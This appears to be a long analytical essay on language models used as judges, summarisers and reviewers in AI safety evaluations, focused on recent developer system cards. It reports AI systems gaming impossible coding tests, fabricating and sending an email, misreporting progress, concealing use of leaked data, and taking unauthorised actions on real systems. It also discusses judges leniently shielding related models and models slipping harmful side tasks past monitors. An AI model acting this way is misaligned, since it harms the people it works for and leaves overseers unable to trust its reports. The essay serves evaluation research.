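Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge's sensitivity measured on threats of violence might therefore be far too high an estimate of its sensitivity to misleading emails sent to a manager.

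A judge can also rank cases well but score them too leniently. *FUSE* (2026), a system for testing dangerous capabilities, compared its judge's scores with the average scores of three experts. The two ranked cases in a broadly similar order, but the judge's scores were about 24 points higher out of 100 on the defence scale and 18 points higher on the other. On the defence scale, the judge understated the danger most in the cases the experts considered most unsafe. A developer could use such a judge to choose which transcripts people read first, but shouldn't compare its scores with a fixed threshold for release.

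Published error rates can be misleading when they are calculated from the wrong total. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had missed. The study reports this as a false negative rate of 9.6% and describes it as missing one violation in ten. But 9.6% is the share of all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The other published figures imply about 195 violations, so the judge missed 13% of them.

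High sensitivity isn't enough either, because a judge that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100%. The judge in *MHSafeEval* caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the counselling messages that experts considered harmful. However, most of the messages in the sample were harmful, and the other results suggest that the judge also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

### When the human graders are wrong

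All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. If people recognise only 80% of the failures in the furniture sessions, even a perfect calculation will give a rate of 4%, because that is the rate people would have found by reading everything. People are likely to miss failures in long transcripts full of code. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human graders may have missed faults, and some of the faults their models found would have been hard for people to spot unaided.

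People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Two of the three experts in *FUSE* gave average defence scores of about 62 out of 100, and the third gave 51. If a developer hired only the third, the same judge model would look much more lenient. Having several people grade each transcript independently at least shows how much the verdict depends on the grader.

People may also defer to the judge model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes in quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone and others saw a model's suggested labels. For the quotations that GPT-4 labelled, the majority's labels overlapped with the model's by 40% when people worked alone and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions.

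The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its answers. The suggestions didn't save time, though people who saw them felt more confident. The people labeling were not safety experts, and the themes were open to interpretation, so experts checking a clear rule might defer less to the model.

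A developer can avoid this by hiding the judge's verdict until the human grader has recorded one, as forensic laboratories do when they control the order in which examiners see evidence. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this procedure to label text in several languages. Showing people the model's answer afterwards still helped, because it sometimes revealed examples they had overlooked. In Mohl and colleagues' final test, people could see the models' output while grading, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

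The developer should also choose the sample of transcripts for human grading after the judge has finished. A judge that could identify those transcripts in advance might grade them more carefully, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Rare failures

Some of the failures that worry developers most may happen once in 10,000 sessions. If people read 10,000 transcripts and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 transcripts with no failures found, assuming the graders missed none.

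A judge can read that many, but its false alarms would far outnumber the failures it caught. Suppose the judge from the furniture example reads 100,000 sessions, ten of which contain a failure. It flags six of the ten and about 1,000 harmless sessions. That is 1.006% of all sessions, compared with 1% if there were no failures, and nobody could measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to tell these rates apart. The judge would still be useful for finding examples, since people could read the roughly 1,000 flagged sessions and pick out the six real failures.

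*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in tests of models that write code. When the researchers labeled ordinary samples, they found no failures in most of the models. One alternative is importance sampling, which draws cases from a setting where failures are more common and then adjusts for the difference. In these tests, its estimates were sometimes far too low, or far too high when one rare failure dominated the result.

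### A skilled relative or a weaker outsider

The best judge available may be closely related to the target, while the only unrelated one is less capable. The judge in the furniture example, which is closely related to the target, catches 60% of the target's failures and 80% of the rival's, and rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose an unrelated judge catches 50% of each model's failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sessions without a failure. It would flag 145 sessions for each model, or 7.25%.

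Without human labels, the outside judge is fairer for comparing the two models because it gives them the same score, while the related judge would make the rival model look worse. Neither judge gives the true rate of 5%.

The related judge is more useful when there are human labels. If people label 200 of the target's sessions and the developer uses the combined method, those labels are as informative as about 330 with the related judge and 230 with the outside judge. The related judge is also better for finding failures. People would find 60 failures by reading the 79 sessions it flags, compared with 50 by reading the 145 that the outside judge flags. The related judge's favouritism matters less once the developer has measured it separately for each model.

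A weaker judge may be as biased as a stronger one, or more so. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, and that this bias was generally larger in small judges than in large ones. A small model from another company could therefore favour the target more than a stronger model related to the target does, if the small model makes the same mistakes as the target.

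A developer that can run both judges can use the related model as the main judge and have people read the sessions that only the outside model flagged. If the two judges' mistakes were independent, this would catch 20 of the 40 failures that the related model missed. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the real number would probably be lower, and people should still read a random sample of the sessions that both judges passed.

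Human labels are a weaker safeguard if a judge related to the target model might be protecting it deliberately. A judge might grade fairly in all but the five most serious of 2,000 sessions. It would look almost perfect in a random sample of 200, which would have only about a 40% chance of including any of those five. When deliberate protection is a possibility, an independent judge is worth using even if it is somewhat less skilled, at least for the failures that would be most serious to miss.

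## What developers disclose about using models in their own safety tests

Outsiders have to rely on what a developer publishes to learn which models worked on a safety test and how closely people checked them. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Opus 4.6 (February) and Mythos 5.1 (September) describe many of these arrangements but leave out some important ones.

### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

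Anthropic disclosed in the February card, in a passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", that Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own tests. It wrote that staff had used the model "extensively" through the company's coding tool, Claude Code, including to analyse results. The company said that it was monitoring the risk of a model interfering with its own tests and that it was developing mitigations.

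In the one-paragraph passage, Anthropic did not say which tests the model worked on, how many changes it made, who reviewed them, or whether anyone reran the tests afterwards. "Analyse results" could mean drawing a graph or deciding which failures counted.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. One was that its standard training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own. That reason doesn't depend on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired, but it does depend on Anthropic's beliefs about earlier models with similar training, which come partly from earlier evaluations. If each new model repairs its own tests, and its good result is then used as a reason to trust the next model, the argument gets weaker with every release.

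The other reason was that Anthropic had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. That reasoning is circular to the extent that the model had repaired the tests that produced the finding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic initially put the chance that the model had dangerous aims at 1%, and that sound tests would detect such aims 80% of the time and never flag a harmless model. A clean result from those tests would lower the chance to about 0.2%.

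If a model with such aims could rig the tests half the time, the tests would expose it only 40% of the time. A clean result would then lower the chance that the model has such aims from 1% to 0.6%. If the model could always rig the tests, a clean result would leave the chance at 1%. A clean result is therefore some evidence against such aims unless rigging is certain to succeed, but its strength depends on how likely the staff were to notice rigging, which Anthropic did not estimate. Anthropic also reported in the card that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors.

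Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz both criticised the arrangement. As under the custody rules, one can object to it without proving that Opus 4.6 did something wrong. The deadline is a weak excuse, since Anthropic decides when to release its models.

The best reply is that the case for Opus 4.6 rested on more than a single piece of software. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately, Anthropic's staff reported on how it behaved in their daily work, and researchers examined its internals. A model hiding dangerous aims would have had to behave well wherever it couldn't alter the test. Anthropic had also tried its audit system on models it had deliberately trained to sabotage the company, and the system identified them with a human reviewer's help.

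For some dangerous capabilities, the results make tampering less plausible, because an effort to make the model seem harmless would lower its scores. Opus 4.6 got nearly 100% on one set of cybersecurity tests and passed most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for short research tasks. Anthropic based its judgment that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher mainly on staff impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could.

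This reply is fairly strong on capabilities but weaker on behaviour, because a rigged behavioural test would produce the good results Anthropic hoped to see. The exercise with the saboteurs shows that the audit can work when nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic would have better evidence if it had repeated the exercise with the software that Opus 4.6 repaired.

### Mistakes that need no hidden aims

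Both of Anthropic's reasons concern a model that is trying to distort its evaluation. A model that is only trying to finish its task can also damage a test or misreport what it did to the test, and the February card contains direct evidence about this.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 programming tasks that were impossible by design and counted how often it cheated instead of giving up. It cheated on 50% of them, and on 23% when instructed to say if a task was unreasonable. It didn't cheat at all on another set of hard problems, chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them. An engineer who asks the model to get a broken test running by morning might not know which kind of task it is.

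The model also overstepped when it operated a computer. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. In a comparison using conversations that users had rated or flagged, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misrepresented its progress on tasks more often than Opus 4.5 did, although another test showed the reverse. A model that behaves this way could fill a gap in the test data with something plausible and report the software as fixed, and staff who expected only sabotage might not look for that.

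Errors in evaluation software are common even without tampering. After the card's release, Anthropic improved its method for catching models that find answers by unintended routes, corrected several of the published scores, and listed the corrections at the front of the card. The score on a web-search test, for example, fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. These changes are tiny and concern ability, not safety, but they show that a developer can recheck a published result and report the difference.

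A more serious gap was discovered later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the month before the card came out, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner's faulty set-up had connected the model to the internet.

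The incident weakens the claim that Anthropic had found no evidence of trouble, because in February the company missed an event in its own records that it later considered serious enough to investigate and report to the affected organisation. The incident isn't good evidence of hidden aims, since the model had been told that nothing around it was real, and no one has reported that Opus 4.6's repairs caused it.

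### Who did what in the September audit

The card for Mythos 5.1 describes more fully which models ran its central test, an automated audit of the model's behaviour based on largely handwritten scenarios. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge and as one of two investigators. The other investigator was a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and is presumably more likely to play a criminal convincingly. Each investigator ran the conversation scenarios once, which largely explains how 2,100 scenario descriptions produced about 4,100 sessions.

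The table includes some related checks from the same card.

| Job | Who did it | Relation to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenario descriptions | Mostly people | Mostly separate |
| Playing the user and the surroundings | Mythos 5 and its helpful-only variant | Predecessor |
| Scoring the audit sessions | Mythos 5 | Predecessor |
| Looking for cheating during training | Opus 4.8 | Older relative |
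| Searching the model's internals for unspoken motives | A Claude model, with people reviewing the grouped findings | Same family, version not given |
| Checking whether the model hid its abilities | "A grader model" | Not given |
| Maintaining the audit software | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic kept the target out of every job for which it named a specific model, but no model from another developer took part in the audit. The September card's alignment section contains no admission like February's about debugging. People or older models may have done the debugging this time, or Anthropic may have continued the practice without mentioning it.

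Anthropic also says that, except where noted, the alignment tests did not use the same software, instructions or detailed scenarios as training. This separation makes it harder for a model to do well just because it has practised the test, but it does not address errors that the target and the judge both learned.

Mythos 5 played the merchant or the manager as the investigator, then scored the same sessions as the judge. If it wrote an implausible email as the investigator, it might well rate that email plausible as the judge. Using a different model in one of the roles would have given some chance of catching the problem.

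Anthropic compares each new model with older ones, and its September comparison included Mythos 5, the predecessor it used as judge. If the same judge scored every model, as seems likely, Mythos 5 graded itself in a fresh context as well as grading the new model, Mythos 5.1. Favouritism by Mythos 5 towards itself would have made Mythos 5.1 look worse by comparison. But Mythos 5 got a worse overall score than Mythos 5.1, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the new model's improvement. Leniency towards the whole family could still have made every Claude model look safer than it was.

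The same arrangement appeared in February, when Anthropic estimated how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misbehaved in conversations with outside users. The small model Haiku 4.5 flagged possible problems and Opus 4.5 confirmed them, so Opus 4.5 was judging its own behaviour as well as its successor's. Anthropic said it had not validated the judgements on some types of problem as fully as it would have liked.

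### A judge with a poor record of its own

A month before the September card came out, the AI Security Institute reported trouble with Mythos 5, the model that served as the card's judge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, and those actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

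A model that breaks a rule may still be able to judge others, just as a person who breaks a rule under pressure may recognise the same offence in someone else. The audit has some evidence that Mythos 5 could do this. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox significantly less often than Mythos 5 did. If Mythos 5 was the judge for both, it must have flagged a good deal of this behaviour in its own transcripts.

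The comparison can't show how much the judge let pass. The audit also measures "motivated reasoning", which includes a model reasoning that its surroundings aren't real when that suits the task. If Mythos 5 accepts such reasoning when it acts, it may also accept it when it grades. To find out, people would have to read sessions that contain such reasoning, including ones the judge passed.

Experts read hundreds of transcripts for the alignment assessment as a whole, "sampled by a variety of means", with extensive help from models. It isn't clear how many came from the audit. Even if the experts had read 500 of the sessions with Mythos 5.1 and nothing else, no human would have read the other seven-eighths, and the assessment also produced tens of thousands of other transcripts.

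To estimate how many failures the judge missed, the experts would need to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Whether they did so matters more than the total. Anthropic's description of the audit gives no figures for the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Its graphs have 95% confidence intervals, but an interval based on the variation between sessions would not cover the judge's consistent mistakes.

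The search of the model's internals also couldn't reveal much about transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had missed, because Anthropic applied it to transcripts that the monitoring had already flagged. A Claude model read translations of the target's internal activity into ordinary language and compared what the target had apparently represented with what it wrote. This can reveal things that the transcript alone doesn't show. In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed to have run a simulation, while the translation described the claim as invented.

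### How the judge changed during 2026

The February audit was smaller, with about 2,400 investigations per model based on several hundred scenario descriptions. Anthropic had just replaced the previous investigator, Sonnet 4.5, with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5. According to the caption of one graph, however, a helpful-only version of Opus 4 both conducted and scored the investigations. The caption may be missing a ".5". If it is accurate, the judge was less closely related to Opus 4.6 than the text suggests, and probably less capable.

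Assuming the missing ".5", the judge in both audits was the target's predecessor. Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1. The September judge was the ordinary model, while the February judge was a helpful-only one. Whether being helpful-only makes a judge more or less lenient is an open question, since removing the training to refuse harmful requests might also change how seriously a model rates such requests in another model's transcript.

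Developers have a sensible reason to keep choosing a recent model as the judge, since older ones tend to be weaker checkers. But a developer that always picks its best available model other than the target will nearly always pick a close relative of the target, so switching to a newer judge doesn't make the two models any less closely related.

Anthropic did use an older model, Opus 4.8, as the judge for some of the September checks. It looked for cheating in training sessions and was also the monitor in tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a harmful side task without detection. In one of these tests, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 22% of attempts with its extended reasoning switched off. That was the highest rate for any model Anthropic had released, even though the monitor could read everything Mythos 5.1 wrote. Anthropic had searched for instructions that made Mythos 5.1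 as stealthy as possible, so the result doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 would miss 22% of ordinary misconduct. It does illustrate that a developer who chooses an older judge for the sake of independence may lose some ability to detect misconduct.

A change of judge also makes scores from different cards hard to compare. If the new judge is stricter, a model could appear to have become less safe between February and September without any change in its behaviour. Anthropic deals with this by reporting scores for several models together in each card. In the July card, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far because Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. This is much more reliable than comparing graphs from different months, provided that the same judge scored all the models.

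A judge's scores can also be hard to interpret within a single card, even when readers know exactly how the judge produced them. cheema objects that the wording and incomplete results in the November card make it unclear how common Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was, and that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

### Practice at other developers

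OpenAI also uses models as graders. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, describes an automated grader that checked whether answers to harmful requests were unsafe. For HealthBench, its set of medical conversations, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade a group of models that included GPT-4.1 itself, and compared its grades with doctors' grades. Anthropic's audits avoided this kind of self-grading, but OpenAI published evidence about the grader's accuracy on that task.

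Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes "assurance evaluations" that staff outside the model's development team carried out before release. The developers received the general findings but not the individual test questions, so they couldn't train the model on those questions. This separation helps with the developer's conflict of interest, but it wouldn't remove the grader's bias if the separate team used a Gemini model to mark the answers.

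Both companies have since released newer models and may work differently now. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable they were. Such comparisons would be easier if every developer listed the same facts for each important test, starting with the exact version of the judge, its relation to the target, and its error rates against human graders.

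### Knowing the practice without knowing the effect

A disclosure can show that a model had an opportunity to distort a result, but not whether it did. Suppose the furniture test has 400 sessions. The judge flags 36, and another 40 crash before the payment step. The target model repairs the software so that crashed sessions count as passes, and the developer reports a failure rate of 9%. Leaving out the crashed sessions would have given 10%.

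If the system card says only that the target helped to debug the software, readers can't tell whether the 9% is right or whether anyone checked it. The developer could check the figure by running the old and new software on the same saved transcripts and having a person examine every session whose result changed. It could then publish the number of changes and both failure rates, which would take little more space than the original disclosure.

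In its first search for further cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts involving internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

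The larger search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in forty, so the result can't rule out a sensitivity slightly above 40%. The known incidents may also have been easier to find, since an AI search had already picked out three of them.

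Outside reviewers can also depend on the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers would have needed the code and the transcripts to check whether Opus 4.6's repairs had changed a result.

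Even an accurate test score may have little effect on how a developer classifies a model's risk. Mowshowitz, writing about the Mythos 5.2 card, complained that Anthropic's risk classifications are ultimately "a function of vibes". He said the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, which he thinks is usually a good one. He wanted to know what result on its biology tests would have led to a different decision. If Anthropic had stated that in advance, readers could at least work out how large an error in the test would have changed the decision.

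## Models that summarise and review safety findings

Readers of a system card see only the findings its writers included, so a card can mislead them even when every number in it is right. Suppose the new model in the furniture test pays without approval in 6% of sessions, compared with 9% for its predecessor, but lies to the manager about half of those payments, while its predecessor lied about a tenth. A summary that reports only the fall from 9% to 6% is accurate, but it omits that the share of sessions in which the model lies to the manager about a payment has risen from 0.9% to 3%.

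The marks behind this summary are correct, so a better judge model would not fix it. Someone has to compare the summary with the material it leaves out, which outsiders seldom have. The experts in McAuliff and Arter's study also showed bias when choosing evidence.

Models already do a lot of summarising before anyone drafts a card. For its June 2026 card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training. Tools running on two older Claude models condensed the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read the summaries and some related transcripts. Anthropic used a similar method on more than a million transcripts from Opus 5's training.

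No team could read that many transcripts without summaries, but a detail that a model drops from an early summary can't reappear in a later one. If each of three rounds kept a worrying detail 90% of the time, about 27% of such details would disappear before a person read anything. The losses might not be random either, because a model that treats a manager's silence as consent may leave out the payment to the timber merchant as routine. Such an omission is harder to catch than a lenient mark, which leaves a record that someone can dispute. To measure how much goes missing, a developer could plant known misconduct in the transcripts and count how often it reaches the summaries that people read.

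### A model's review of the September card

Anthropic also asks a model whether the company's account of the findings is fair, and publishes the answer. For the September 2026 card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section, which covers whether Mythos 5.1 behaves as Anthropic intends. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's Slack channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct subagents, other model sessions that each take on part of a job.

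Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out important concerns or had other serious flaws, and told it not to look for minor mistakes. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion to publish. The opinion could not reveal commercially sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims that the company did not feel it had substantiated.

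Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was "an accurate and unusually candid summary", that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data, and that Anthropic had reported setbacks as plainly as improvements. It listed three reservations, all about omissions.

One concerned the incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox at a partner organisation. Anthropic's staff had grouped this incident with two other observations, which the draft included in a total but did not describe. Anthropic replied that it needed the outside partners' approval to describe those two, and that it considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. This is a reasonable explanation, but readers have to trust the company's ranking. Without the reviewer's comment, they would not know that staff had linked the three cases.

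Mythos 5 also objected that the draft did not mention a borderline audit result about sensitive content. Anthropic replied that the result was within chance variation. That is usually a good reason to omit a result, since an audit that scores several dozen kinds of behaviour will show some differences by chance. But the reviewer added that product changes had since addressed the issue, which suggests someone at the company had thought it worth addressing.

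Anthropic's weakest reply is to the remaining reservation. Mythos 5 pointed out that the published list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as having few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that staff had mainly discussed behaviours too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions, which it considered an inherent limitation of behavioural tests rather than a temporary blind spot. But a permanent limitation matters at least as much to readers as a temporary one. More scenarios designed to provoke a rare behaviour could also show whether the model is capable of it, even if they couldn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

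Anthropic did not say it had changed the draft in response to any of these points. It published the points beside its replies, so readers could learn about the omissions and judge the excuses.

### Earlier reviews and their effect on the text

The practice seems to have started in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, has no such review in its table of contents. Anthropic says the Opus 4.7 card did include one, and the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives that card's release date as 16 April. The reviews continued until at least September. The table covers the five from May onwards.

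| Model under test | Reviewer | What the reviewer thought was missing or underplayed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | The lack of a specific test for one kind of cheating in training |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | The reasons for decisions that staff expected to worsen some results |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | A habit of taking shortcuts around approvals, and the full range of setbacks on narrow types of harm |
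| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Passing on other agents' claims unchecked, and internal measurements of overconfidence |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | Two related observations, an audit result and some blind spots |

Anthropic described the reviewer's access in nearly the same words each time, and all five opinions were favourable. The reviewer was always a Claude model other than the target. For the two Mythos models, the reviewer had also been the judge in the audit, so it was checking a description of its own marks. If those marks were too lenient, the draft would still match the data and the reviewer would find nothing wrong.

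During about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic concluded that this had not led to worse behaviour. Mythos Preview wrote in its review that no evaluation tested specifically for "training-gaming", in which a model behaves in whatever way it expects training to reward. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements, but two passages in the published card still state its conclusion without mentioning the missing test. Someone who read the list of key findings and skipped the review would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

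Mythos Preview also reported finding "no false statements" in that draft. But the published card says twice that Opus 4.8's rate of misleading coding summaries was five times lower than Mythos Preview's, while giving the rates as 3.7% and 27.6%, which differ by a factor of about seven and a half. The version that Anthropic corrected on 3 June still has this inconsistency. The mistake is small and understates the improvement, Anthropic had asked the reviewer to ignore mistakes like this, and someone may have introduced it after the review. Still, a favourable review evidently doesn't guarantee that the figures are consistent.

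In its June review of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview wrote as if it were the model under test, referring to "my alignment properties". Anthropic pointed out the error and said the review was slightly warmer than the reviewer's own list of concerns seemed to merit. Anthropic published the review without that list, so readers saw a summary of a summary.

The confusion about identity does not prove favouritism. In Anthropic's label tests, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was hardly more lenient when told that Claude had written a transcript. But those tests measured scores out of ten, and a reviewer can soften the tone of a public statement without changing any scores.

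### A conversation that changed the review

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic published a revised opinion that Mythos Preview wrote after a short conversation with a member of staff. In the original version, Mythos Preview wrote that the draft omitted two setbacks in how Sonnet 5 followed guidelines for messages to suicidal users. It also raised a concern that the draft included too little about Sonnet 5 leaking confidential information without being asked.

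Anthropic explained that it had historically treated the guidelines for suicidal users as outside the scope of the alignment section. The card has a separate section on mental health. Mythos Preview investigated the leaks further and concluded that they had not become more common overall. Both changes may have been correct, and a good reviewer sometimes changes its mind when it learns more.

Only one side took part in the conversation. Custody evaluators avoid this problem by not discussing the substance of a case privately with one parent, and a court can demand any drafts they shared with a lawyer. Anthropic partly met this standard by describing the dropped concerns in a caption, but it did not publish the original review or the conversation, so readers can't tell whether the employee supplied new facts or simply pushed back. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was among the recent Claude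 models least likely to agree when a user insisted on something false, which is some evidence that it didn't drop the concerns just because the employee pushed back.

In the revised review, Mythos Preview also criticised the draft in the target's favour, for not saying that most of the bad behaviour in the audit had appeared only when an investigator deliberately provoked it. It described one passage as gentler than the internal version but within an author's normal discretion. Another reader might disagree, but neither party quoted the two versions, so readers cannot compare them.

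The July review of Opus 5 is the best evidence that a review can change what Anthropic publishes. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. The draft did not discuss this, and Mythos 5 recommended acknowledging that the audit had limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic replied that it planned to include such settings in future. In September, it acknowledged "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" in the introduction to its next alignment assessment. This closely matches the recommendation, though Anthropic may have reached that view without the review.

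It is harder to tell what changed in July. Mythos 5 ended its review with the sentence "We made revisions in response to this review", writing as if it were the company. Either the model wrote this before anyone could have made the revisions, or someone updated the text later. Anthropic's reply mentions only future plans. Mythos 5 also wrote that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. The published list of staff feedback puts this habit first but gives no figure for it. If Anthropic published the passages it changed after each review, readers would know what had changed.

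### An insider with instructions from the developer

The strongest argument for these reviews is that a model can be given access to internal discussions. An outside reader can check whether a card is consistent, but can't know which worries its authors discussed and left out. Even METR's reviewers worked from a report that Anthropic had prepared. A model can search thousands of internal messages in the time available before a release, and it has no career at the company to protect. When it finds an omission, its objection may be the only public sign that anything is missing.

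But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote the question and limited what the reviewer could publish. It asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal discussions, so the review can at most establish that the company published what it believed. If Anthropic has overlooked something, a reviewer won't find it in the company's messages. For example, in May nobody at the company had yet found the January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's systems, so a reviewer searching Slack that month could not have learned about it there.

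*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post by an outsider who had only the public card, identifies a possible flaw in one of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic had suppressed patterns inside Opus 4.8 that represent an awareness of being tested, to see whether the model would behave worse without them. The post points out that suppressing one meaningless pattern, included as a control, reduced the model's talk of being tested about as much as suppressing the awareness patterns did, so the drop may have come from disturbing the model in general. Mythos Preview had credited Anthropic with acknowledging that awareness of testing might distort its results, but its published review did not question the experiment.

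Anthropic also had trouble getting a fresh opinion. When Mythos Preview could search freely, it found its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card in the company's message archive and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8, even though the new session began with no memory of that review. Anthropic then asked it not to read or rely on discussions of previous reviews, and told it where it might come across them.

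The fingerprint examiners who heard about Madrid showed that telling people to ignore something is a weak safeguard. Since Anthropic knew where the earlier reviews were, it could have removed them from the reviewer's search. It could also control the order of the work, as forensic laboratories do. The reviewer would read the internal discussion and list the most serious concerns before seeing the draft. Otherwise the draft's choice of topics could influence which messages the reviewer looks for.

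A developer could fairly easily measure how often such a reviewer catches an omission. It could make 20 copies of a finished draft, delete a different important finding from each, and give each copy to a new session of the reviewer with the same internal messages. If the reviewer noticed 12 of the deletions, its catch rate for omissions of that kind would be about 60%. The developer should also include some intact copies, because a reviewer that reports an omission in every draft would otherwise score well. None of the five published reviews comes with a result like this, so readers can't tell how much reassurance to take from "no material misrepresentations".

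### Whether models report their own failures

A reviewer may also describe its own work inaccurately. Mythos 5 wrote that it had spot-checked figures, but did not list which ones. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos 5 had once invented the result of a security check on a software package after failing to find the information it needed. Monitoring detected such security-related inventions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so the spot checks were probably real. A developer could check such claims by having the reviewer record each figure it checked and where it found the original, then having a person repeat a few of the checks.

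The most relevant evidence comes from the coding test in the Opus 4.8 card, in which a model summarised a partly failed session that appeared to be its own work. The user asked for a status report or a description of the changes, and sometimes praised the work first. The user never asked directly whether anything had gone wrong, because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would volunteer problems the user would probably not notice.

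Digital Applied (2026), citing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These figures roughly fit Anthropic's statement in May that Opus 4.8's rate was nearly 17 times lower than Sonnet 4.6's. If these results carry over to safety work, the choice of model matters a great deal. A developer that had Sonnet 4.6 write up its failed tests would learn of only about a third of the problems unless it asked.

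Digital Applied also shows how a summary can mislead with correct numbers. It states that earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time, but the figure it cites is for Sonnet 4.6, which had the worst result. Mythos Preview, also an earlier model, did so in 27.6% of cases.

That 27.6% is also awkward because Anthropic chose Mythos Preview to look for omissions in its May and June cards. In the coding test, Opus 4.8, the subject of the May card, left out problems far less often than its reviewer did. This does not show that Mythos Preview was a poor reviewer, because the coding test presents the work as the model's own and does not mention omissions, whereas the reviewer read someone else's draft and was explicitly told to look for them. A model that fails to volunteer bad news may still find it when asked, but Anthropic would need to test reviewing separately to know.

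In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to report a number calculated from flawed data. For example, the program might replace a broken measurement with zero, which distorts the average. Models that failed usually noticed the questionable calculation and reported the result anyway. Something similar could happen in the furniture test if the software counted crashed sessions as passes. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this failure, while Opus 4.8 never reported a false number. Anthropic cautions that these tests are simple and short, and that models are most likely to fail in long sessions.

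The wording of a question can also affect how much a model admits. In tests on its internal systems, Anthropic found that every Claude model tested sometimes concealed having seen data it was not supposed to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when the test called this "cheating". Mythos 5 volunteered much more often than earlier models that it had seen leaked information, but it was dishonest roughly as often as they were.

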